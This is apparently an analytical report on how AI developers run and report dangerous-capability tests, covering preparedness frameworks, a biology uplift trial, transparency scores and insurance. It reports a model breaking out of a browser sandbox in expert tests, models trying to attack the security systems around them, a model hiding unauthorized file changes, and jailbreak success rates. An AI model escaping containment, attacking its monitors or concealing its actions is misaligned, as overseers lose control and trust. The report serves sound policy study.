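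## How inconclusive danger tests are reported

If a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer may have to add safeguards or even halt development. The developer usually runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and pays for whatever follows, so it can gain from a weak test or an ambiguous verdict. How much it gains depends on what its framework requires when the evidence is unclear.

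### What a finding costs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model at the High level could make an existing danger much worse, for example by helping people with only basic training to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

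GPT-6 Astra gives some idea of how much an inconclusive test can disrupt a developer's work. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, it paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also begun to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that its monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The threshold did not cause all of the disruption, because OpenAI had already paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face.

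Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also disrupt customers' legitimate work by mistaking it for misuse, and that a flagged task sent through the API would stop.

A developer that wants to avoid these costs doesn't have to falsify anything. It can give the model few attempts and poor tools, recruit too few human subjects, or run a test without deciding in advance what score would count as dangerous. (It can also avoid testing, or leave too little time for it, as earlier sections described.)

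OpenAI's framework limits some of this discretion. Staff set "indicative thresholds" for the automated tests beforehand, and OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. But the final verdict also reflects "holistic judgment". A group of OpenAI leaders makes a recommendation, which the company's top management can reject. Judgment is useful when a test turns out to be faulty, but it also means that people with a stake in the launch interpret the borderline results.

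### A trial that supports two verdicts

The most careful public test of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology was inconclusive. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through harmless versions of the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

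The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

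Other measures favored AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

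A developer could accurately report that a randomized trial found no significant effect, and a critic could just as accurately report that the trial did not rule out AI doubling success on a typical task. The combined estimate implies roughly a 13% chance of at least a doubling, if the uncertainty is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. Whether 13% is reassuring depends on how bad a doubling would be, which the trial can't determine.

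The trial was too small because the researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to tell those apart. Rare successes need much larger groups. With a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

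where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, n comes to about 320, more than four times the size of the actual groups. If all 640 people attended the trial's 39 four-hour sessions, they would spend about 100,000 hours in the laboratory. No developer could do that for every release, and the models would be out of date by the end. Two new ones came out during the eight weeks of this trial.

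Hong and colleagues reported both sides of the result in their summary, called the study underpowered, and warned against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The industry's Frontier Model Forum paid for part of the work, but the researchers had registered their main measure in advance and didn't know who was in which group. After the trial ended, they lowered the pass mark for producing a virus because participants had received too little material, but they didn't yet know which group the change would benefit. By contrast, a company deciding whether its own model has crossed a threshold generally knows the consequences of each answer.

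### Who has to prove what

A developer could apply either of two rules to a trial like this. It could add safeguards only if the trial shows a statistically significant effect, or it could add them unless the trial rules out a doubling. The biology trial's results would lead to no safeguards under the first rule and to safeguards under the second.

The rules also give developers reasons to run different tests. Hong and colleagues estimated that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Under the first rule, a model that doubled the odds would go without safeguards 64% of the time after a trial like theirs, compared with 20% of the time after a trial with 80% power. If the safeguards would cost $50 million (an invented figure), the smaller trial would save the developer of such a model $22 million on average, plus the added cost of a larger trial.

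Under the second rule, a small trial costs the developer money because it can't clear even a harmless model. At the success rates in this trial, a developer would need about 460 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling when the model has no effect. The developer might well decide that adding the safeguards is cheaper than running the trial.

The second rule still lets developers benefit from poor testing if they don't draw out the model's full abilities, because a large trial of a badly configured model could give a precise but falsely reassuring result.

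On the burden of proof, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was closer to the second rule. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that stronger safeguards applied if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. OpenAI's framework is less clear. It commits the company to start working on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but if the automated tests stay below their indicative levels, the advisory group may conclude the model lacks the capability and stop there.

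### What developers decided

If developers always played danger down, they would report borderline results as passes. Several prominent decisions went the other way.

| Model | Date | Danger | Developer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Biological and other weapons | Not determined, stronger safeguards applied |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | Treated as High as a precaution |
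| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Cyberattacks | Treated as High as a precaution |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Novel biological or chemical weapons | Threshold not crossed, but a less clear judgment than before |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 7, 2026 | Cyberattacks | Critical not ruled out |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 1, 2026 | Cyberattacks | Critical |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against weapons-related requests and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out the need for these protections because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on key tests. It called the protections a precaution, although a company rule required them for any model it couldn't show to be well below the threshold. But Anthropic had written that rule itself and had started building the protections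 before it needed them.

A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Users would notice no difference, but the provisional label leaves the company more freedom. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The label also lets the company avoid saying outright that its product can help people make weapons, a statement that could be used against it in a lawsuit.

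OpenAI used similar wording two months later for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but applied its High safeguards. It took the same approach to cyberattack risk with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

These decisions cost money and annoyed some users, so they are evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But they all concerned a lower threshold, for which the developer already had safeguards or had nearly finished them. When the next threshold would have required more, developers have usually been firmer in saying that the model had not reached it. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, it also ruled out the need for ASL-4.

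Anthropic's later cards continue the pattern. The company distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5. Mythos 5 came closer to the CB-2 threshold. Its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, says that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model does not cross CB-2, but admitted that this was much less clear than its earlier judgments. The admission helps readers, but it also raises the question of why such an unclear case counted as "not crossed" at CB-2 when an unclear case had triggered safeguards for Opus 4.

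Astra is the main exception, because OpenAI declared it to be at the highest level in its framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It then ran more tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can write attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

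OpenAI could hardly have argued after these results that the model was below the threshold, so the verdict is little evidence of how it would treat weaker results. The earlier "cannot rule out" statement is better evidence. OpenAI published it within a day, before it had to, and stopped some of its work on Astra as a result. But the provisional wording was also useful to the company. A definite Critical verdict on August 7 would have raised the question of whether OpenAI had to halt all development, since it had not yet specified the safeguards for that level. Instead, it continued the work that met its new security rules. On September 1, OpenAI gave the definite verdict and announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and it launched the model two days later. An engineer would call this order sensible, but it also meant that the verdict came too late to delay the launch by much.

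### Do the published results support the verdicts?

Many more models have passed their danger tests than have triggered new safeguards, and critics have found the reasoning behind some of those passes hard to follow. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He complained mainly that the companies published strong scores and concluded that the models were safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

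OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping beginners to create biological threats. It reported four biology tests of o3, which did so well on the first that OpenAI thought the test was reaching its limit, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't say what score would have put o3 over the threshold. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, unlike Opus 4, was below the level of concern for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what its pass marks meant or which tests had led to that judgment.

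Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude, and the next version scored only 0.24. METR had obtained 0.51 from the first version. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a similar test, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman admitted that he had picked these examples and that nobody outside the companies could do a systematic analysis. Still, the examples show that an ordinary choice of method can change a score more than a new generation of models does.

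One commenter defended Anthropic's very high pass marks by arguing that current tests are nearly worthless as measures of practical ability. The tests rarely require a model to remember much or keep learning over a long project, so a model can beat experts on them and still be of little use to an attacker. The biology trial gives this argument some support. Its participants used o3, Gemini 2.5 models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the same models whose scores alarmed Stein-Perlman, and hardly any participants completed the core tasks. But the results came out in February 2026, so the companies could not have relied on them in 2025. If the companies doubted that written tests predicted real danger, they could have said so in their reports and named the evidence that would convince them.

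This criticism falls on the developers that publish enough detail to be criticized. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared reports from seven developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave figures for their biological tests and stated how the results related to their frameworks. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber dangers but gave no numbers. The institute found no dangerous-capability tests from DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, or from xAI for Grok 3. A company that saw Stein-Perlman criticize three detailed reports might conclude that it would attract less criticism by publishing as little as Meta did.

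Companies changed their wording soon after his post. In a follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now all said their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that their case for safety now depended on blocking misuse and preventing theft. This partly answers his criticism, because a company that assumes its model is dangerous no longer has to defend a doubtful claim that the model passed its tests.

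The old problem remains at the higher thresholds. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's later verdict that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. The verdict depended mostly on people testing the model by hand and judging that its strategic advice, ideas and technical guidance fell short of an expert's. The reviewers knew of no automated test for CB-2 newer than the one in the Claude Opus 4.8 card from May 2026. Testing by hand is a reasonable method because experts can notice weaknesses that a multiple-choice test would miss. But outsiders can't reproduce an expert's judgment, and Anthropic chooses how much of it to publish.

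### Changing what a threshold triggers

A developer's gain from a weak test is the cost of finding a danger multiplied by how much the test reduces the chance of finding one. In the earlier example, the smaller trial saved $22 million when safeguards cost $50 million. If safeguards cost $10 million, it would save only $4.4 million, so the company would have less reason to avoid a finding. Loosening a framework's safeguard requirements can therefore lead companies to test more honestly, but it can also reduce the protection that follows a finding.

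OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause protects OpenAI from losing customers to a careless competitor, so it has less to lose by admitting that a model is dangerous. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards, and OpenAI may have trouble confirming what safeguards a rival uses if the rival publishes a thin system card or none. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

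The same revision dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical role, and stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger. A model just short of High now has no official label, so readers depend on phrases such as "on the cusp". One critic quoted by Fortune accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the document. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. OpenAI placed a model over that Critical threshold less than 17 months after publishing it.

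Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under the old pledge, finding a model dangerous could in principle have stopped the company's main business while rivals carried on, so the company had a very strong reason not to reach that finding. The new policy removes most of that incentive, but it also gives outsiders less reason to care about the finding, which is no longer enough to require a pause.

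The new policy also gives thresholds a smaller role. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic now puts less emphasis on yes-or-no verdicts and more on regular reports about the overall risk from all its models. This suits inconclusive evidence better, because Anthropic can explain a doubtful result in a report instead of having to answer yes or no. But critics will find it harder to show that the company broke a rule.

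A developer can also change the outcome by rewording the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database tracking companies' policies, records such a change in the Opus 4.8 card. The CB-2 threshold previously covered models that could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading the new threshold is harder to meet. Within weeks, the company made its unclear judgment that Mythos 5 had not met it. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model, but the company could remove the suspicion by publishing a verdict under both wordings.

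OpenAI is revising its framework too, now that its models have reached levels that were hypothetical when it wrote most of the text, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2025, the company had said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. A company that writes its rules while a model waits for release has a reason to fit them to the model, though the changes OpenAI has announced so far mostly make the rules stricter. In November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. These put the burden of proof on the developer, much like the rule that required a trial to exclude a doubling.

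As developers admit more danger, the doubt shifts from whether a model is dangerous to whether its safeguards work. OpenAI reported that, in one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but about one attempt in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI gave no pass mark for the test in its September announcement. OpenAI has other safeguards behind those refusals, including filters and monitoring. In another test, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how many times it ran the test, and a few dozen runs could easily miss a rare failure.

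## Interviews and scoring studies on whether buyers reward disclosure

A developer that reports a danger in detail may have to add safeguards, delay a launch or defend a lawsuit. It has more reason to accept those consequences if customers prefer well-documented models. Researchers have interviewed people who sell AI to American local governments and people who buy it, and have scored large developers on how much they disclose. They didn't track purchases, so their evidence on what buyers reward is indirect.

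### What vendors tell local governments

In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for companies that sell AI to governments. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, wrote the form and keeps a searchable public registry of completed ones. In practice, vendors must submit a FactSheet before joining the coalition or selling to its members.

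The researchers interviewed nine vendor employees and ten employees of public bodies. They also scored 39 completed FactSheets on several topics, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, ten the middle one and only seven the top one. One vendor wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods".

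The form also had a question about how well the product performed, and 21 vendors gave no results. Of those, 18 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no figure. Vendors that did give figures often left out what they had tested the product on. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a buyer can't compare with a rival's figure because the rival may have used harder questions. Others reported business benefits, such as cutting the time staff spend writing reports by 70 to 90 percent. That helps a buyer decide whether the product is worth its price, but doesn't show how many errors the reports contain.

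If buyers assumed the worst about a blank answer, vendors with good results would have published them. Perhaps buyers don't, or perhaps many of these vendors had never measured performance and so had no results to publish. The FactSheets don't show which explanation is correct. The coalition also gives vendors little reason to be precise, because it mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, so a vague answer gets a product into the registry as easily as a detailed one.

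### Why vendors hold back

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about rivals and about public-records laws, which let anyone request documents that a government holds. "Everything's FOIAed," said one, referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. Another didn't want to describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". xAI has similarly claimed that its training data is a trade secret, but these vendors were speaking anonymously to researchers and had no lawsuit to win, so they had less reason to exaggerate. Kuehnert and colleagues also list legal risk and "limited incentives" as causes. They drew the conclusion about incentives themselves from the interviews.

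The vendor who complained about records requests also said that companies that share more with state and local governments get a "better opportunity", but did not say that disclosure had won a contract. The vendor was a one-person company selling an AI governance platform, so it stood to benefit if governments cared about documentation.

The buyers wanted different things. A finance specialist in a small city didn't want technical explanations and asked only how the AI would solve the problem. An AI program manager in a much larger city was "always thinking about training data", partly because of the risk to women and people of color. Vendors and officials acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. Agencies often look instead for certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO standards, which cover a company's general practices but provide little information about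 how its model behaves. If a certificate satisfies a buyer, the vendor gains little by adding several pages of test results.

None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees, and eight of the nine people came from companies with 50 or fewer. A frontier developer has lawyers to handle records requests and staff to run tests, so its reasons for disclosing little may differ. The sample also came from organizations involved with a coalition that promotes disclosure, and companies outside it may be more secretive. The evidence about buyers probably applies better to frontier developers, because a city that struggles to interpret one accuracy figure from a small vendor won't find a 300-page system card any easier.

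The small vendors also depend on the large developers for information. Many build their products on models such as GPT-4 and can't describe the training data because they don't know what it was. Several suggested adding standard answers to the form for widely used models, since "everyone is using GPT". A city's question about training data reaches OpenAI only if the vendor passes it on. But a good system card could help many vendors answer their own customers, so the developer may benefit from sales to buyers who never deal with it directly.

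### Enterprise sellers in the Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions. A developer earned a point for each topic on which it published enough information about its main model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4. The topics ranged from training data and water use to whistleblower policy. The average score was about 41.

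Most of the questions have little to do with dangerous capabilities, so the table also gives each company's points on the ten that cover risks and safeguards, calculated from the published percentages.

| Company | Main customers | Total out of 100 | Risks and safeguards, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | Businesses | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | 66 | 6 |
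| Anthropic | Both | 46 | 7 |
| Google | Both | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | Businesses | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Both | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Both | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | Consumers | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Both | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | Both | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Both | 14 | 0 |

(Wan and colleagues also give lower totals for Anthropic and Meta in one passage, but the totals here are the ones that produce their published average.)

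The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. The four business-focused companies averaged 68 points, against 30 for those that serve both markets and 22.5 for the two consumer companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses demand more information because a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks. IBM appeals to a similar concern in its advertising, contrasting its models with others "trained on pirated data".

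The pattern is unlikely to be pure chance. Four companies picked at random from the 13 would include the top three in 10 of 715 possible selections, or 1.4%. However, the researchers also compared companies by country, by whether they release their models openly and in several other ways, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look striking by chance.

Whether a company wrote its own report explains part of the gap. Seven companies wrote their own for the Index, and the researchers wrote the other six from public sources. Those six scored about half as high. All four business-focused companies wrote their own, but so did Google, Meta and OpenAI, which averaged only 36.

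Companies also chose whether to take part, and one declined, saying this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. If the researchers had given it a score of 14 anyway, the average for business-focused companies would have dropped from 68 to 57.

A third explanation is that the top scorers have less to lose by disclosing. IBM said one of its Granite models cost $10 million to build, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7–8 million. The developers whose models probably took the most computing power disclosed the least about it. A company with a fairly cheap model may publish more because rivals would gain little from what it discloses, even if its customers don't care. Amazon, a far larger company, also sells its models mainly to businesses, yet it scored slightly below Google.

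With only 13 companies, researchers can't separate these explanations. They would need companies of similar size, with similarly expensive models, that sold to different kinds of customers. The division by customer is also rough, because Wan and colleagues classified each company by whether it had a consumer app, a service for programmers or both. A company that earned nearly all its money from businesses would count as "both" if it also had an app.

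### Safety results in particular

The advantage of business-focused companies is much less clear on risks and safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned seven of the ten points, more than Writer, AI21 Labs or Amazon. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release. Any demand from their customers wasn't enough to make Writer and Amazon do the same.

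A business customer may care more about risks to itself. A company could worry about copyright claims if the developer of the model it uses trained that model on pirated books, whereas a virology score relates to a danger that falls mostly on others.

The gap between capability results and risk results also suggests that developers think customers care more about capability than safety. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but four published risk results on time. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could increase a company's legal liability. Either would produce this gap, so the numbers can't show how much of it comes from customers' indifference to safety.

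### Why the largest developers score in the middle

Five of the companies belong to the industry's Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues infer that major companies want to avoid ranking particularly low but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

That is plausible, since a company at the bottom of a public ranking attracts bad publicity and one that moves from fifth place to second may gain nothing. But we can't tell from the scores alone what the companies were aiming for. These are large companies with expensive models and plenty to protect, so they could have arrived at similar totals without thinking about the ranking. Wan and colleagues knew of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. Companies with similar totals also made different choices. Google and Amazon finished two points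 apart but got different results on 18 of the 100 questions.

Meta doesn't fit this explanation well. Fear of a poor rank evidently did little to stop its score from falling from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and it didn't publish a technical report for its Llama 4 model.

Stanford HAI's summary for the public, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), attributes current practices mainly to how highly each company values transparency, and less to incentives across the industry. Scores ranging from 14 to 95 show that companies have room to choose, but they don't explain why companies choose as they do. IBM, for example, may value transparency because its customers ask for it.

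### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score on the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two figures aren't comparable, so the drop doesn't show that any reward for openness has shrunk. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 questions as the first edition. For 2025, the researchers wrote 55 new questions, adapted 36 and left nine unchanged. They also set a higher standard. A company could previously earn a point with a broad description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

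The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the Index in 2025 and averaged about 22 points. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49 in 2025, which the published changes imply was only 5 or 6 points lower than in 2024. Some of that smaller fall may come from the stricter questions, and some may come from the researchers having to write the reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024.

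Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it had trained on, despite finishing third overall. These details matter little for safety.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers contacted a different and longer list of companies in 2025, which may explain part of the drop. One company said its team was too busy, which suggests it saw little to gain.

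Companies disclosed more when the researchers kept pressing them. After receiving draft scores, companies corrected or added to their answers on about 19 questions each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Some published their measures against model theft for the first time. A large customer could probably obtain more disclosure than academics with no money to spend.

### What federal agencies ask for

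The US government has started to ask for documentation when it buys language models. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, Vought (2025) told agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report problems, and a model, system or data card. In a May 2026 policy letter, the US Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) made documentation standards and contract safeguards mandatory across the department to carry out the memorandum.

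The requirements are meant to keep federal AI truthful and politically neutral. According to the memorandum, cards often include a model's risks, safeguards and test scores, but it doesn't require results on dangerous capabilities. A card that left out biological weapons could be acceptable. For agencies that want more detail, the memorandum suggests additions such as tests for political bias and the instructions that the developer gives the model. The requirements exclude national security systems, although the memorandum encourages agencies to apply them there where practicable.

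The rule gives developers a reason to have some kind of card. It gives them less reason to release the card on time, because an agency that buys a model months after its launch won't notice that the card came out six weeks late. It also gives them little reason to make the card thorough, because agencies only need enough information to judge truthfulness and neutrality, and a short card might provide that.

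Agencies can create a stronger incentive by using the documents to compare bids, which the memorandum allows if they announce it in advance. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency awards 10 of 100 points for documentation, and that a full card earns eight points and a thin one three. If the extra five points raise a vendor's chance of winning from 30% to 35%, and the contract would bring $20 million in profit, the full card adds $1 million in expected profit. It adds nothing over a thin card if the agency only checks that a card exists.

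The memorandum also acknowledges that agencies often buy models through resellers, and that what a reseller can tell them depends on the developer's cooperation. Small vendors described the same difficulty to Kuehnert and colleagues. A federal agency has more bargaining power than a city because it can make the documents a condition of payment and end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a failure. The arrangement expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

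These purchases could provide the direct evidence that the interviews and the Index lack. Researchers could check whether better-documented bidders won more often when agencies scored the documentation than when agencies only requested it for similar contracts. They would have to account for other ways in which agencies that score documentation may be more careful buyers. It would be simpler to show purchasing staff two offers that differ only in their system cards and ask which they would choose, but people may be more conscientious in an experiment than with a real budget.

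### Answers that only the customer sees

Private companies commonly send suppliers a questionnaire about security and data before signing a contract, and those buying AI can add questions about testing. Suppliers can usually answer in confidence. The vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed were cautious largely because they expected anything they wrote to become public, so they would presumably tell a private customer more.

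Demand from business customers could therefore lead to good documentation that the public never sees. A bank negotiating a large contract might get detailed test results from a developer under a confidentiality agreement, while a small company reading the public system card learns much less. The developer would earn the reward for disclosure, G in the earlier sum, without publishing those results. The Index counts only public information, so it would leave out this exchange and may underestimate how much developers tell their largest customers.

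### Trust and sales

The claim that documentation builds trust can refer to trust in the developer's honesty or in its product's safety. A frank system card can increase one and reduce the other. A customer who reads that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview hid unauthorized changes to files might trust Anthropic more for admitting it but trust the model less.

Neither kind of trust necessarily leads to a sale. The finance specialist who asked only whether a product solved the problem might well have bought from a vendor that disclosed almost nothing about its AI. OpenAI scored 35 on the Index, and Wan and colleagues call it the most valuable private company in the world in the same paper. It might have sold even more with better disclosure, but its middling score clearly hasn't kept it from succeeding commercially.

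The interviews support a modest link between documentation and belief in a vendor's honesty. Vendors and officials described the FactSheet as a sign of good faith and a way to start a conversation, after which the buyer could ask better questions. But existing trust can also make disclosure possible. A privacy specialist in a large city recalled a vendor that had filled in the form, imperfectly, because it "felt safe in the relationship with us". So if customers trust well-documented vendors more, the documents may not be the cause.

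Buyers can also misplace their trust. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that a completed form may look like openness while giving the buyer nothing to verify. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and suggest that governments add independent audits, trials and tests of their own.

A city could check a vendor's claim of 90% accuracy by trying the product on 100 questions from its own residents. If the product answered only 72 correctly, bad luck would be very unlikely to explain it, and the city would have good reason to doubt the vendor's other claims. Customers can't test a system card's claims about biological weapons this way, so they have to rely on outside testers or on how truthful the developer has been about claims they can check.

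## Insurance terms and regulatory penalties

A city can't check what a system card claims about biological weapons, but an insurer might, because insurers employ specialists to judge risks and lose money when they judge badly. Governments can also encourage developers to publish documentation by fining those that don't or giving legal protection to those that do.

### How a document could lower a premium

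An underwriter prices an insurance policy by estimating how often customers will claim and how much. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses that all use the same AI model. The chance that a business makes a full claim in a year is either 0.2% or 1.8%, depending on how safe the model is. Without documentation, the insurer considers both rates equally likely. It expects ten claims, but it needs enough money for about 23 to be able to pay in 19 years out of 20. If it charges for the expected claims plus 10% of the extra money it holds beyond them, each business pays about $11,300.

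If documentation showed which figure was right, the premium would be about $2,300 for the safer model and $18,700 for the more dangerous one. These average $10,500, which is $800 less per policy than the insurer would charge without documentation. The insurer charges the extra $800 because all the customers depend on one model. If each customer used a different model, low losses from the safer models would largely offset high losses from the more dangerous ones, and the insurer could charge $10,500 without any documentation.

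The developer of the safer model stands to gain much more than $800 per policy, since proof that its model is safer would cut its customers' premiums by about 80%. Once it published this proof, insurers would be suspicious of models without any, as in the economists' unraveling argument. But customers pay the premiums, so the developer benefits only if cheaper insurance brings it more business.

The insurer also has to estimate the chance of a claim from a test result. It can't predict from a virology test score how many customers will sue over bad advice. EconoFact notes that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents to predict their losses. Insurers could need years to collect enough claims to learn which parts of a system card predict them, and developers replace their models every few months.

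### Insurers that exclude AI

An insurer that can't price a risk can refuse to cover it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) from a business's general liability policy if the harm arose out of generative AI. A narrower one removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a separate kind of policy for harm caused by products.

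The exclusions apply when generative AI caused the harm. In the published descriptions, they make no exception for well-documented models, so a business using a model with a 300-page system card would lose the same cover as one using a model with no card.

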